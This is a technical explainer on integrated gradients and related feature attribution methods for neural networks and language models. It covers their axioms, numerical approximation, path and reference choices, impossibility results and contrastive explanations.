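A developer can read integrated gradients scores as parts of a total. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. For one molecule in their chemistry experiment, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and unbonded pairs −3%. Gradient norms cannot be read this way because they do not add up to a change in the output.

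### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have, because they distrusted the available experiments. When they altered an input and measured the change in output, they could not tell whether an odd result came from the attribution method, the model or the unnatural input.

| Axiom | Requirement | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
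|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the reference differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score | Fails | Satisfies |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output has a score of zero | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same scores | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores | Satisfies | Satisfies |
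| Symmetry | Two features have equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Completeness | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) | Fails | Satisfies |

The plain gradient fails sensitivity and completeness because of saturation. In the opening example, x is the only feature and the outputs differ by 1, but the gradient with respect to x is 0. The gradient satisfies the other four axioms because of basic properties of derivatives, such as the derivative of a sum being the sum of the derivatives. Taking the gradient's norm also breaks linearity, because the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to zero but their norms add up to 2.

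How much the failures matter depends on what the scores are for. Sensitivity, as defined here, concerns the difference from a reference input, so a researcher studying the effect of small changes has little reason to require a method to satisfy it. The failures matter much more when someone presents gradient × input scores as each token's contribution to the output.

Implementation invariance counts against DeepLIFT, an earlier method that also explains the difference from a reference input. For each unit in the network, DeepLIFT divides the change in the unit's output between the two inputs by the change in the unit's input. It then passes these ratios back through the layers in place of slopes. A ratio taken across a bend is not zero merely because the function is flat at the end, so DeepLIFT avoids saturation, and it does so in one backward sweep. But the chain rule does not generally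 hold for such ratios, and the scores can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

F₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

F₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

These networks have the same output for every input. Going from the reference (0, 0) to the input (3, 1) raises both outputs from 0 to 1. In F₁, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so the ratio of the change in output to the change in this value is 1/2. The first input raises the value by 3 and the second lowers it by 1, which gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In F₂, the value goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The inputs change the value by 2 and −1, so their scores are also 2 and −1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

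It is less clear whether the difference matters in practice. A developer usually has one network to explain, and DeepLIFT's scores add up to the right total in both cases. But the example does show that the scores depend on more than the model's input–output behaviour.

### Sharing a cost

Integrated gradients uses the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley method, developed in economics in 1974 to divide the cost of a joint project among participants who demand different amounts of it. Each participant pays a price per unit equal to the marginal cost of their demand, averaged as all demands grow from zero in proportion. In integrated gradients, the target output replaces the cost, the input's dimensions replace the demands, and the reference input replaces zero demand.

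Suppose two participants with demands x₁ and x₂ share a project that costs (x₁ + x₂)². If their demands are 1 and 3, the total cost is 16. When both demands have reached a fraction α of their final size, the marginal cost of either participant's demand is 2 × 4α = 8α. This averages 4 per unit as α goes from 0 to 1, so the participants pay 4 and 12, in proportion to their demands.

This seems fair because the cost depends only on total demand. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, call the principle proportionality and concede that it seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining machine learning models. Two dimensions of an embedding may not be interchangeable in the way that investors' dollars are.

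### Computing the integral in steps

No closed formula exists for the integral in an ordinary network, so programs approximate it by a sum over m points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x_i′) × (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

The program builds the m inputs along the line, runs the model forward and backward on each, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by x − x′. With m = 1 and a reference of zero, the result is gradient × input.

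With m = 5, the opening example uses the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and the score is 0.8. The output rose by 1, so the completeness gap (the difference between the true change and the sum of the scores) is 0.2. For any odd m, the gap in this example is 1/m, so 21 steps bring it below 5%.

The gap is a useful convergence check because measuring it takes only the outputs at the two ends of the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true change, and they advised developers to increase m if it did not. Their translation system, a highly nonlinear recurrent network, needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

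Recent language models can need 500 steps or more. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on 100 examples from each of three datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon3 7B, the gap changed little beyond about 500 steps. Qwen2.5 7B converged more slowly and less regularly, so they used 1,000 steps for it.

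Convergence also varies between inputs in the same dataset. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the gap for 25,450 samples with 6,941 features each. For standard integrated gradients, the median gap was about 0.003, but the largest was more than 200,000 times the smallest. A step count that suits a typical input may therefore be too low for others, so it is safer to check the gap on every input.

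Integrating over m steps takes m forward and m backward passes. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured, 500 steps run one after another would take 48 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second for a single gradient. Batching the points shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. But the number of passes does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes in its account of the method for bank forecasts.

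Better placement of the points can reduce m. For a smooth function, doubling m in the sum above roughly halves the gap once m is large enough. Gauss–Legendre integration chooses the positions and weights of the points so that m of them give the exact integral of any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this property in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, where they build graph networks entirely from polynomial operations. A network with three of their blocks needs only four points for a result that is exact apart from rounding. Transformers contain operations that are not polynomials, such as softmax, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

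### What a small gap leaves open

The exact scores add up to the true change, so the completeness gap equals the sum of the errors in the approximate scores. Errors of opposite sign cancel. Take the function

F = x₁² − x₂² + 1.5x₃

with all three inputs moving from 0 to 1:

| Steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
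| 50 | 1.02 | −1.02 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

With one step, the gap is already zero, but two of the scores are twice their true size and x₁ wrongly ranks above x₃. A large gap proves that some scores are inaccurate, but inaccurate scores can also produce a small gap if their errors cancel.

A more direct check is to recompute the scores with more steps and compare them one by one. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for a related method that divides an image classifier's output among routes through the network. The total was already within 1% of the true change at the lowest settings. The individual contributions at 64 steps differed from their values at 512 steps by at most a hundredth of a typical contribution.

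*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based models of the Earth system, reports that 4 steps accounted for 99.42% of a change in predicted temperature and 64 steps for 99.99%. It treats the 64-step scores as the ground truth because of the second figure. That figure alone does not justify this, since it measures only the total, but *GNN-VIEW* also tests the individual scores by correlating those at m steps with those at 2m.

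The same caution applies to GradientSHAP. It draws a random reference input from a collection and a random point on the line from that reference to the actual input. It then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the two inputs, and averages the results over many draws. The exact scores add up to the output on the actual input minus the average output on the references. A finite sample only approximates these scores, and halving the typical sampling error takes four times as many draws.

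Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, used Captum's version on classifiers that answered multiple-choice medical questions, with other questions as references. The classifiers were built from language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The target output was a measure of uncertainty, the gap between the lowest and highest probability that the model allows for its answer. They used 512 draws for the smaller model and averaged three runs of 1,024 draws for the larger one. They ranked tokens by the length of each token's contribution vector, which is never negative, but checked completeness with the signed sum. In controlled examples, they found that rankings could be stable while the scores themselves were inaccurate. A developer who only needs the top few tokens may accept that, but anyone who reports shares of a total also has to check the values.

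### Same total, different shares

Even with no numerical error, completeness determines only the sum of the scores. A rule that gave the whole difference to the first token would satisfy it too. The proof above works for any suitably smooth path between the two inputs, not just a straight line, and different paths can divide the total differently. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x₁x₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it:

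| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Change x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Change x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

This objection is serious because users want each input's share, not just the total. Sundararajan and colleagues respond with an argument from symmetry. The two inputs play the same role in x₁x₂ and are equal to each other at both ends of the path, so any difference between their scores comes from the path, not the model. Of the paths in the table, only the straight line gives them equal scores.

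The 2017 paper turned this reply into two uniqueness claims, both of which needed correction. It claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry.

Lundstrom and colleagues found the error in the first claim. Its proof relied on a theorem about cost sharing, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. The theorem does not carry over to neural networks, because their output can fall as an input grows and scores can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues interpret the claim as allowing only paths on which no input reverses direction, and a path that doubles back is a counterexample. For x₁x₂, suppose the path goes once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through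 (1, 0) to (1, 1). The scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, and the method satisfies the other three axioms, yet x₁ gets a negative score although raising it never lowers the output.

Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from their reference values towards their actual ones. With this axiom in place of implementation invariance, they prove that the remaining methods are exactly the averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. Integrated gradients is one of many methods in this class.

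The second claim fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, and it satisfies the axiom as stated. The axiom rarely constrains the path for text, since two dimensions of a learned embedding almost never have exactly the same value. However, Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line without a justification for another path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) offers noise reduction as a justification for adapting the path to the model, and says that the adapted path preserves both completeness and symmetry.

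Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the loophole by requiring that the scores stay the same when the units of an input change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every input differs from its reference value, a change of units can set all the reference values to 0 and all the actual values to 1. Symmetry then applies to every pair of inputs, so they must all move together along a straight line. Changing the units back keeps the line straight.

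The requirement is reasonable for embeddings, whose scale is arbitrary. Doubling one dimension of every embedding and halving the weights that multiply it leaves all predictions unchanged. Integrated gradients are also unchanged if the reference is rescaled too, but the gradient in that dimension halves, which can change how gradient norms rank the tokens. Because the requirement is reasonable, the repaired symmetry argument is a good reason to prefer the straight line to any other single path.

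The case for integrating along a straight path does not rule out averaging over several paths. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averages the resulting changes over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), it gives each input 1/2. Integrated gradients give the full 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They object to Shapley–Shubik on practical grounds, because the number of orders is the factorial of the number of inputs and even one order takes as many model calls as there are inputs.

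Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example in which the two methods differ more sharply. If the output is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and both inputs move from 0 to 2, integrated gradients attribute 100/101 of the total to x₁, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley–Shubik method attributes half to each input. They consider the equal split naive, but someone who wants to know which inputs were necessary could reasonably defend it, because the output is zero if either input is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

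## The case for fixing the question before the method

Other researchers doubt that a token has any importance apart from a particular question about the model. A developer may want to know whether a prediction would stay the same without a word, or how much of the prediction the word accounts for, and the answers can differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the common methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that each depends on assumptions, such as what counts as an absent input and which reference to compare with. They argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

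### Two words and two models

Two inputs are enough to produce such a disagreement. Let a be 1 if a text contains a certain word and 0 if it does not, and let b do the same for a second word. In one model, either word suffices for an output of 1:

f = a + b − ab

In the other, the output is 1 only if the text contains both words:

f = ab

The text to explain contains both words, so the input is (1, 1) and both models output 1. The either-word model behaves like the earlier film-review model with two harsh words. Its slopes, 1 − b and 1 − a, are both 0 at this input, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) give ½ and ½. The both-words model is the product used earlier to compare paths. Its slopes, b and a, are both 1 at this input, but integrated gradients along the straight line from (0, 0) also give ½ and ½.

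| Method | Either word suffices: scores of a and b | Both words needed: scores of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient norm, gradient × input, SmoothGrad | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

A developer who sees only the integrated gradients from (0, 0) cannot tell which model produced them. The gradients differ between the models, and they correctly predict that deleting a word changes nothing in one and removes the whole output in the other. But the gradients cannot be read as each word's share of the output change, because they add up to 0 in one model and 2 in the other, while the output rises by 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in both. Of the methods in the table, only integrated gradients divide this change between the words.

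With the reference (0, 1), the question changes to what the first word adds to a text that already contains the second. The first word adds everything if the model needs both words and nothing if either suffices, so integrated gradients from this reference do distinguish the models. The second word gets a score of 0 because it doesn't change between the reference and the input.

The gradient works here because, with one word fixed, each formula is linear in the other, so the slope equals the effect of removing that word. A network could produce the same four outputs without being linear between them. For example, replacing a and b in ab with 3a² − 2a³ and 3b² − 2b³ keeps the four outputs, since these expressions also go from 0 to 1, but they are flat at both ends. The new model still outputs 1 only when both words are present, yet its gradients at (1, 1) are both 0, the same as when either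 word suffices. The only reliable way to measure the effect of removing a word is to remove it and run the model.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result about this kind of ambiguity in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). The result applies to any method that satisfies completeness (the scores add up to the change in output from the reference) and linearity (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' scores). Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy these conditions. SHAP averages over orders, as the Shapley–Shubik method does, and usually uses a collection of references.

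Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading attribution scores as a hypothesis test. A user looks at the scores and decides between two claims about the model, for instance that a small increase in some input raises the output or that it lowers the output. The user's rule has one probability of being right when the first claim is true and another when the second is true, each calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A user who ignores the scores and picks the first claim with probability p is right with probability p when that claim is true and 1 − p when the second is true, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher sum.

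A single input is enough to see why. Take the reference 0, the input 1 and the functions

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both f₁ and f₂ are 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for both. But at x = 1 the slope of f₁ is 1 and the slope of f₂ is 3 − 4 = −1, so a small increase in x raises f₁ and lowers f₂. A rule that uses only the score can't distinguish the two models. If it predicts "raises" with probability p, it is right with probability p for f₁ and 1 − p for f₂. The same problem arises with more inputs, because a model can be a sum of such functions, one for each input, and integrated gradients and SHAP then score each input from its own function.

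The proof requires that the class of possible models include functions that bend in this way, a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues consider easy for neural networks to meet. It also requires references outside the small region that the question is about, since otherwise the function would have no room to bend. Under these conditions, "no better than random guessing" describes the worst case for a particular kind of question. It doesn't mean that the scores are random, because the score of 1 correctly measures how much each output rose from the reference.

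The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues analyse them separately. In the example, the gradient distinguishes f₁ from f₂. The sign of a nonzero gradient always gives the direction the output moves for a small enough step, but how small the step must be depends on the model. If the question concerns a step of fixed size, a rich class contains models whose output rises at first and then falls before the step ends.

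Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) are more critical of gradients in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if the functions that match both the explanation and the model's prediction form a less complex set than those that match the prediction alone. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If the user knows beforehand only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative by this definition, because a function with a given slope at that point can take almost any values elsewhere.

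The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are low. Suppose the slope is 4 and the second derivative never exceeds 2 in size. A step of length h then raises the output by at least 4h − h², so every step shorter than 4 raises the output. Without the limit on curvature, the slope of 4 guarantees nothing about any particular step. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such limits, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Their analysis concerns tabular data, and useful curvature limits are hard to obtain for large language models.

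### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise naming the task that an explanation is for. They consider "understanding" a model undefined without one. Their examples include determining how a person's income affects their predicted probability of defaulting on a loan, and whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Once the task is specific, they recommend running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task, and they prove that this simple approach can outperform both SHAP and integrated gradients.

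Many questions about text can be tested directly with little compute. To find out whether a classifier would change its answer without a certain name, a developer can remove the name and run one extra forward pass. The compute needed grows quickly when the question is open-ended. A text of 200 tokens has 200 single removals, 19,900 removals of two tokens, and more than 10⁶⁰ possible subsets. Attribution scores can help to choose which few to test, as they can with single-token swaps.

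### Do trained models behave like the worst case?

One reply to the theorem is that training may rarely produce functions like f₂. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on smooth enough models, methods that satisfy completeness, sensitivity, linearity and a continuity condition all equal gradient × input plus a remainder, which is zero if the model is linear. For f₂, gradient × input is −1 and the complete score is 1, so the remainder is 2, and all of it comes from curvature. If a trained model is nearly linear between the reference and the input, the remainder is small and a complete score indicates the local slope.

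The evidence on this is mixed. The same paper cites earlier theory and experiments in which integrated gradients and DeepLIFT behaved much like gradient × input on deep ReLU networks. However, a model that was linear along the path would need only one integration step, and the language models that Wang and Atanasova tested needed about 500. Those models are clearly quite nonlinear somewhere between the reference and the input. The nonlinearity could be mostly near the reference, but then the total still includes changes that have little to do with the model's behaviour near the actual text.

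Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real tabular and image data, and report that the failures their theorem describes also occur in these networks. None of these tests used a language model, so how often a trained language model produces the theorem's worst case is an open question. The answer probably differs between tasks.

*Feature salience* (2026) compares image classifiers trained with watermarks that helped to predict the class, with watermarks that did not, and without watermarks. Every attribution method gave watermarks high relative importance, around 2, in all three settings. The study's preferred explanation is that the methods favour visually prominent features, such as areas of high contrast. A network that never saw a watermark in training might still respond to one, so the scores may describe its behaviour correctly. But they do not answer the developer's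 question of whether the network learned to use watermarks as a clue.

Developers also cannot avoid choosing a question by running several methods and trusting the consensus. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the results of SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input for features inside a network with the measured effects of changing those features. Agreement among the methods did not track agreement with the measured effects. The two-word models show how this can happen. For each model, integrated gradients from (0, 0) and the average over both orders of adding the words give the same values, ½ and ½, but neither method matches the effect of removing a word.

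*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) disputes that complicated functions are the main difficulty. It distinguishes its own impossibility result from that of Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem it reads as assuming functions with many linear pieces. Its own result concerns simple functions with a single group of correlated features, for which scores on individual features already fail. It proposes scoring groups of features. The two-word models support the idea, since both are simple and no pair of single-word scores can describe either completely. One extra number for the pair is enough:

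f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This is 1 if the model needs both words and −1 if either suffices. However, the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the length of the text, so someone has to decide which groups to score.

### One approximation, several neighbourhoods

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) offer a way to work out which question each method answers. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the network around the actual input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which the linear model should closely match the network, and in how they measure the error.

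For gradient methods, the error is the squared difference between the network's slopes and the linear model's slopes. Let w be the slopes of the linear model. SmoothGrad adds random noise ξ to the input x, and the best fit minimises the average of

‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖²

The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so w is the average gradient over the noisy inputs, which is the definition of SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks, w becomes the plain gradient. For integrated gradients with a zero reference, the neighbourhood consists of copies of the input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1. The slopes to match are taken with respect to the scaling, which introduces the multiplication by x.

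| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Noise around the input, shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Noise of a fixed size around the input | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes with respect to the scaling |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes with respect to the scaling |
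| Removing one feature | Copies of the input with features set to zero | Outputs |

In the model that needs both words, the gradient at (1, 1) gives the linear approximation a + b − 1, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) give (a + b)/2:

| Input (a, b) | Actual output | Prediction from the gradient | Prediction from integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | ½ |
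| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

When one word is missing, the gradient's approximation is right and the one from integrated gradients is wrong. The reverse is true when both words are missing. No linear function matches all four outputs, so a better method could not remove this conflict.

Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no free lunch theorem. No matter how well a linear explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between the network and the closest linear model. They prove this by finding an input that the explanation predicts badly and building a neighbourhood around it. The result is unsurprising, since a linear function cannot match a curved one everywhere. It is useful mainly because it shows that we cannot ask for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

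They illustrated this on a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 health and economic figures. For each of 100 test cases, they altered the features that a method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. When they set the features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient × input and the removal-based methods did best, but when they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

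Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by whether it recovers the weights of a model that is already linear. On the earlier linear example, 5a + b, the plain gradient does so, while integrated gradients and gradient × input return each input's contribution. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the plain gradient or SmoothGrad for continuous data, or integrated gradients without the final multiplication. This is a weak reason to reject the usual version of integrated gradients, because its users want contributions, which it measures exactly on a linear model. Adopting the proposed criterion means deciding to ask about weights rather than contributions before comparing the methods.

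The framework is harder to apply to text. Han and colleagues consider continuous noise invalid for discrete data, and say that none of the eight methods makes general discrete changes, such as swapping one word for any other. The gradient methods can still run on a language model's embeddings, but a good fit on altered embeddings does not guarantee one on edited texts.

### Why this token rather than that one

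A question about a model has to specify an output as well as a change to the input. Asking why a language model predicted a token is broad, because the token has to suit the grammar, topic and tone at once. Yin and Neubig narrow the question by naming an alternative token, which they call the foil. For example, they ask why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead of "crying" after the prompt "Can you stop the dog from".

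The target output becomes the difference between two logits. By the softmax formula, the probabilities of a target token t and a foil f have the same denominator, so it cancels from their ratio:

z_t − z_f = log(p_t / p_f)

The contrastive gradient for the token embedding x_i is

g*_i = ∇(z_t − z_f) = ∇z_t − ∇z_f

and Yin and Neubig use it in two scores, the L1 norm of g*_i and the dot product g*_i · x_i. They also define a contrastive form of ablation, which measures how much the difference between the two outputs falls when they set x_i to zero.

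Suppose "from" has a gradient × input score of 4 for both "barking" and "crying", since both have the "-ing" ending it requires, and "dog" scores 1.5 for "barking" and 0.2 for "crying". An ordinary explanation of "barking" ranks "from" first. In the contrastive explanation, "from" scores 0 and "dog" scores 1.3. Yin and Neubig found this pattern in GPT-2, where "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying" and "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking".

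Contrasting works with most attribution methods. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applies it to six, including integrated gradients, and describes the contrastive score as the target's score minus the foil's. This description is correct for gradient × input, ablation and integrated gradients, which are linear in the target output, but not for gradient norms. If a token's gradient is (1, 0) for the target and (−1, 0) for the foil, the two norms are equal, so subtracting them gives 0. The contrastive gradient is (2, 0) and its norm is 2, correctly reflecting that the token can shift the balance between the two outputs.

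To test whether contrasting finds better evidence, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Katherine can't help herself", the word that rules out "himself" is "Katherine". They ranked the tokens by score and took the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first such word, so that a perfect method scores 1. These are some of the results for GPT-2:

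| Grammatical rule | Average distance to the evidence, in tokens | Random scores | Gradient × input: ordinary → contrastive | Ablation: ordinary → contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.468 → 0.791 | 0.764 → 0.964 |
| Verb agreement with a distracting noun | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 → 0.631 | 0.434 → 0.502 |
| "That" or "those" before a noun, adjective between | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 → 0.482 | 0.583 → 0.680 |
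| "That" or "those" directly before a noun | 1.00 | 0.449 | 0.983 → 0.603 | 0.604 → 0.363 |

In the first three rows, contrasting raised the scores of both methods, and ordinary gradient × input did worse than random numbers. The last row shows the reverse. Ordinary gradient × input tends to score the token just before the prediction highest, and in these sentences that token happens to be the evidence, so its 0.983 is largely a coincidence of position. That does not explain why contrastive ablation fell below chance. The gains were also less consistent on GPT-Neo, where contrasting lowered the gradient × input score for pronoun gender from 0.786 to 0.747.

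The test assumes that the model relies on the same word a grammarian would, so strictly it measures plausibility. The assumption is safer here than in most such tests, because a preference for "herself" in the "Katherine" sentence can hardly come from anything but the name or a general bias towards one pronoun.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 considered more likely. Half the examples were ones where GPT-2 was wrong, so knowing the right word was no help. In total they collected 4,000 answers:

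| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Ablation | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive ablation | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The benefit of contrasting was small and may not be real. The study's statistical model estimated it at 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did about as well as chance with any explanation, and these are the cases a developer most needs to understand. With ablation, contrasting raised the students' ratings much more than their accuracy, so a contrastive explanation may feel more helpful than it is.

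Later work applies the idea to those failures. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) takes an incorrect token that a large language model produced on a realistic benchmark, pairs it with a plausible alternative and explains the difference between their logits. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the difference back through the network one layer at a time, using special rules instead of ordinary gradients. The choice of a contrastive target is thus independent of the choice between gradients and integration. The second choice still has to be made, because the difference between two logits can depend on two words in either of the ways shown in the two-word example.

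The quality of a contrastive explanation depends on its foil. When a model makes an error on a benchmark, the known correct answer is often a good foil, but open-ended text rarely provides one. Yin and Neubig reduced the problem by computing explanations for frequent target words against 10,000 foils and grouping the foils whose explanations were similar. Female pronouns formed one group when the target was "he", and inanimate nouns such as "fruit" and "ship" formed another when the target was a noun for a person. A developer could therefore try one foil from each group instead of thousands, though the groups come from GPT-2 and may differ in other models.

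## The reference input: zero, padding, mask or another text

Integrated gradients explain the difference between two outputs, so a developer has to decide which input to compare the text with. In cost sharing the starting point is obvious, because participants who demand nothing cost nothing. Text has no obvious equivalent, and researchers use several substitutes:

| Reference input | What the scores explain | Main difficulty |
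|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | The change as all embeddings grow from zero | Zero has no fixed meaning in an embedding space |
| Padding tokens | The change from filler of the same length | Training may not determine how the model reads filler |
| Unknown-word tokens | The change from a text of unrecognised words | The token can carry information of its own |
| Mask tokens | The change from a text with every word hidden | Few models learn from fully hidden texts |
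| Average embedding | The change from the centre of the vocabulary | The average matches no token |
| Sample of real texts | The difference from the average output on the sample | The result depends on the sample |
| Edited text | The effect of the edit | Unchanged tokens score zero |

### Three effects on a score

The reference x′ affects a token's score in three ways. It sets the total of all the scores, F(x) − F(x′). It sets the difference x_i − x_i′, which multiplies the average gradient. It also sets where the path begins, and so the points where the program computes gradients.

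Through the path, one token's reference value can change another token's score. Take F = x₁x₂ with the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, r). The starting output is 0 for every r, and x₁ always travels from 0 to 1. Its score is the average value of x₂ along the path, (1 + r)/2, and the score of x₂ is (1 − r)/2:

| r | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | ½ | ½ |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

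The scores add up to 1 each time, but x₁'s score is 1, 0.5 or 0. Embeddings contain negative numbers, so a value of −1 is as possible as 0.

### Tokens that match the reference

If a token's embedding equals its reference value, the distance is zero and so is the score, whatever the gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts danger for a patient with a blood sugar level of 0. With a reference of all zeros, blood sugar scores zero, although such a level would be fatal. The paper also shows that with a black image as the reference, integrated gradients never highlight black pixels, even if those pixels form the object in the picture.

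With text, it is sometimes useful that a token scores zero when it matches the reference. BERT-type models add markers at the start and end of every text. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) keep these markers in the reference so that they score zero. But a matching token can also be important. In a fill-in-the-blank prompt, the mask token shows BERT which word to predict, yet it always scores zero if the reference consists of mask tokens.

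Each layer of a transformer takes in one vector per token and produces an updated vector for each. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, June 2026) measures how much every incoming vector in a BERT layer contributes to one token's updated vector. One of its reference inputs replaces all the incoming vectors with that token's own incoming vector. The scores then measure what the other tokens add, but the token's own score is zero no matter how much of its old vector the layer kept.

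Suzuki and colleagues estimate the missing score in two ways. Suppose the other tokens' scores add up to 10. If a zero reference gives the token 2 and the others 5 in total, the first rule keeps that proportion and assigns the token 4. The second rule uses the token's attention weight on itself. If that weight is 0.2, the rule assigns 10 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.5. A final rescaling restores completeness. They leave open whether either rule has a unique theoretical justification.

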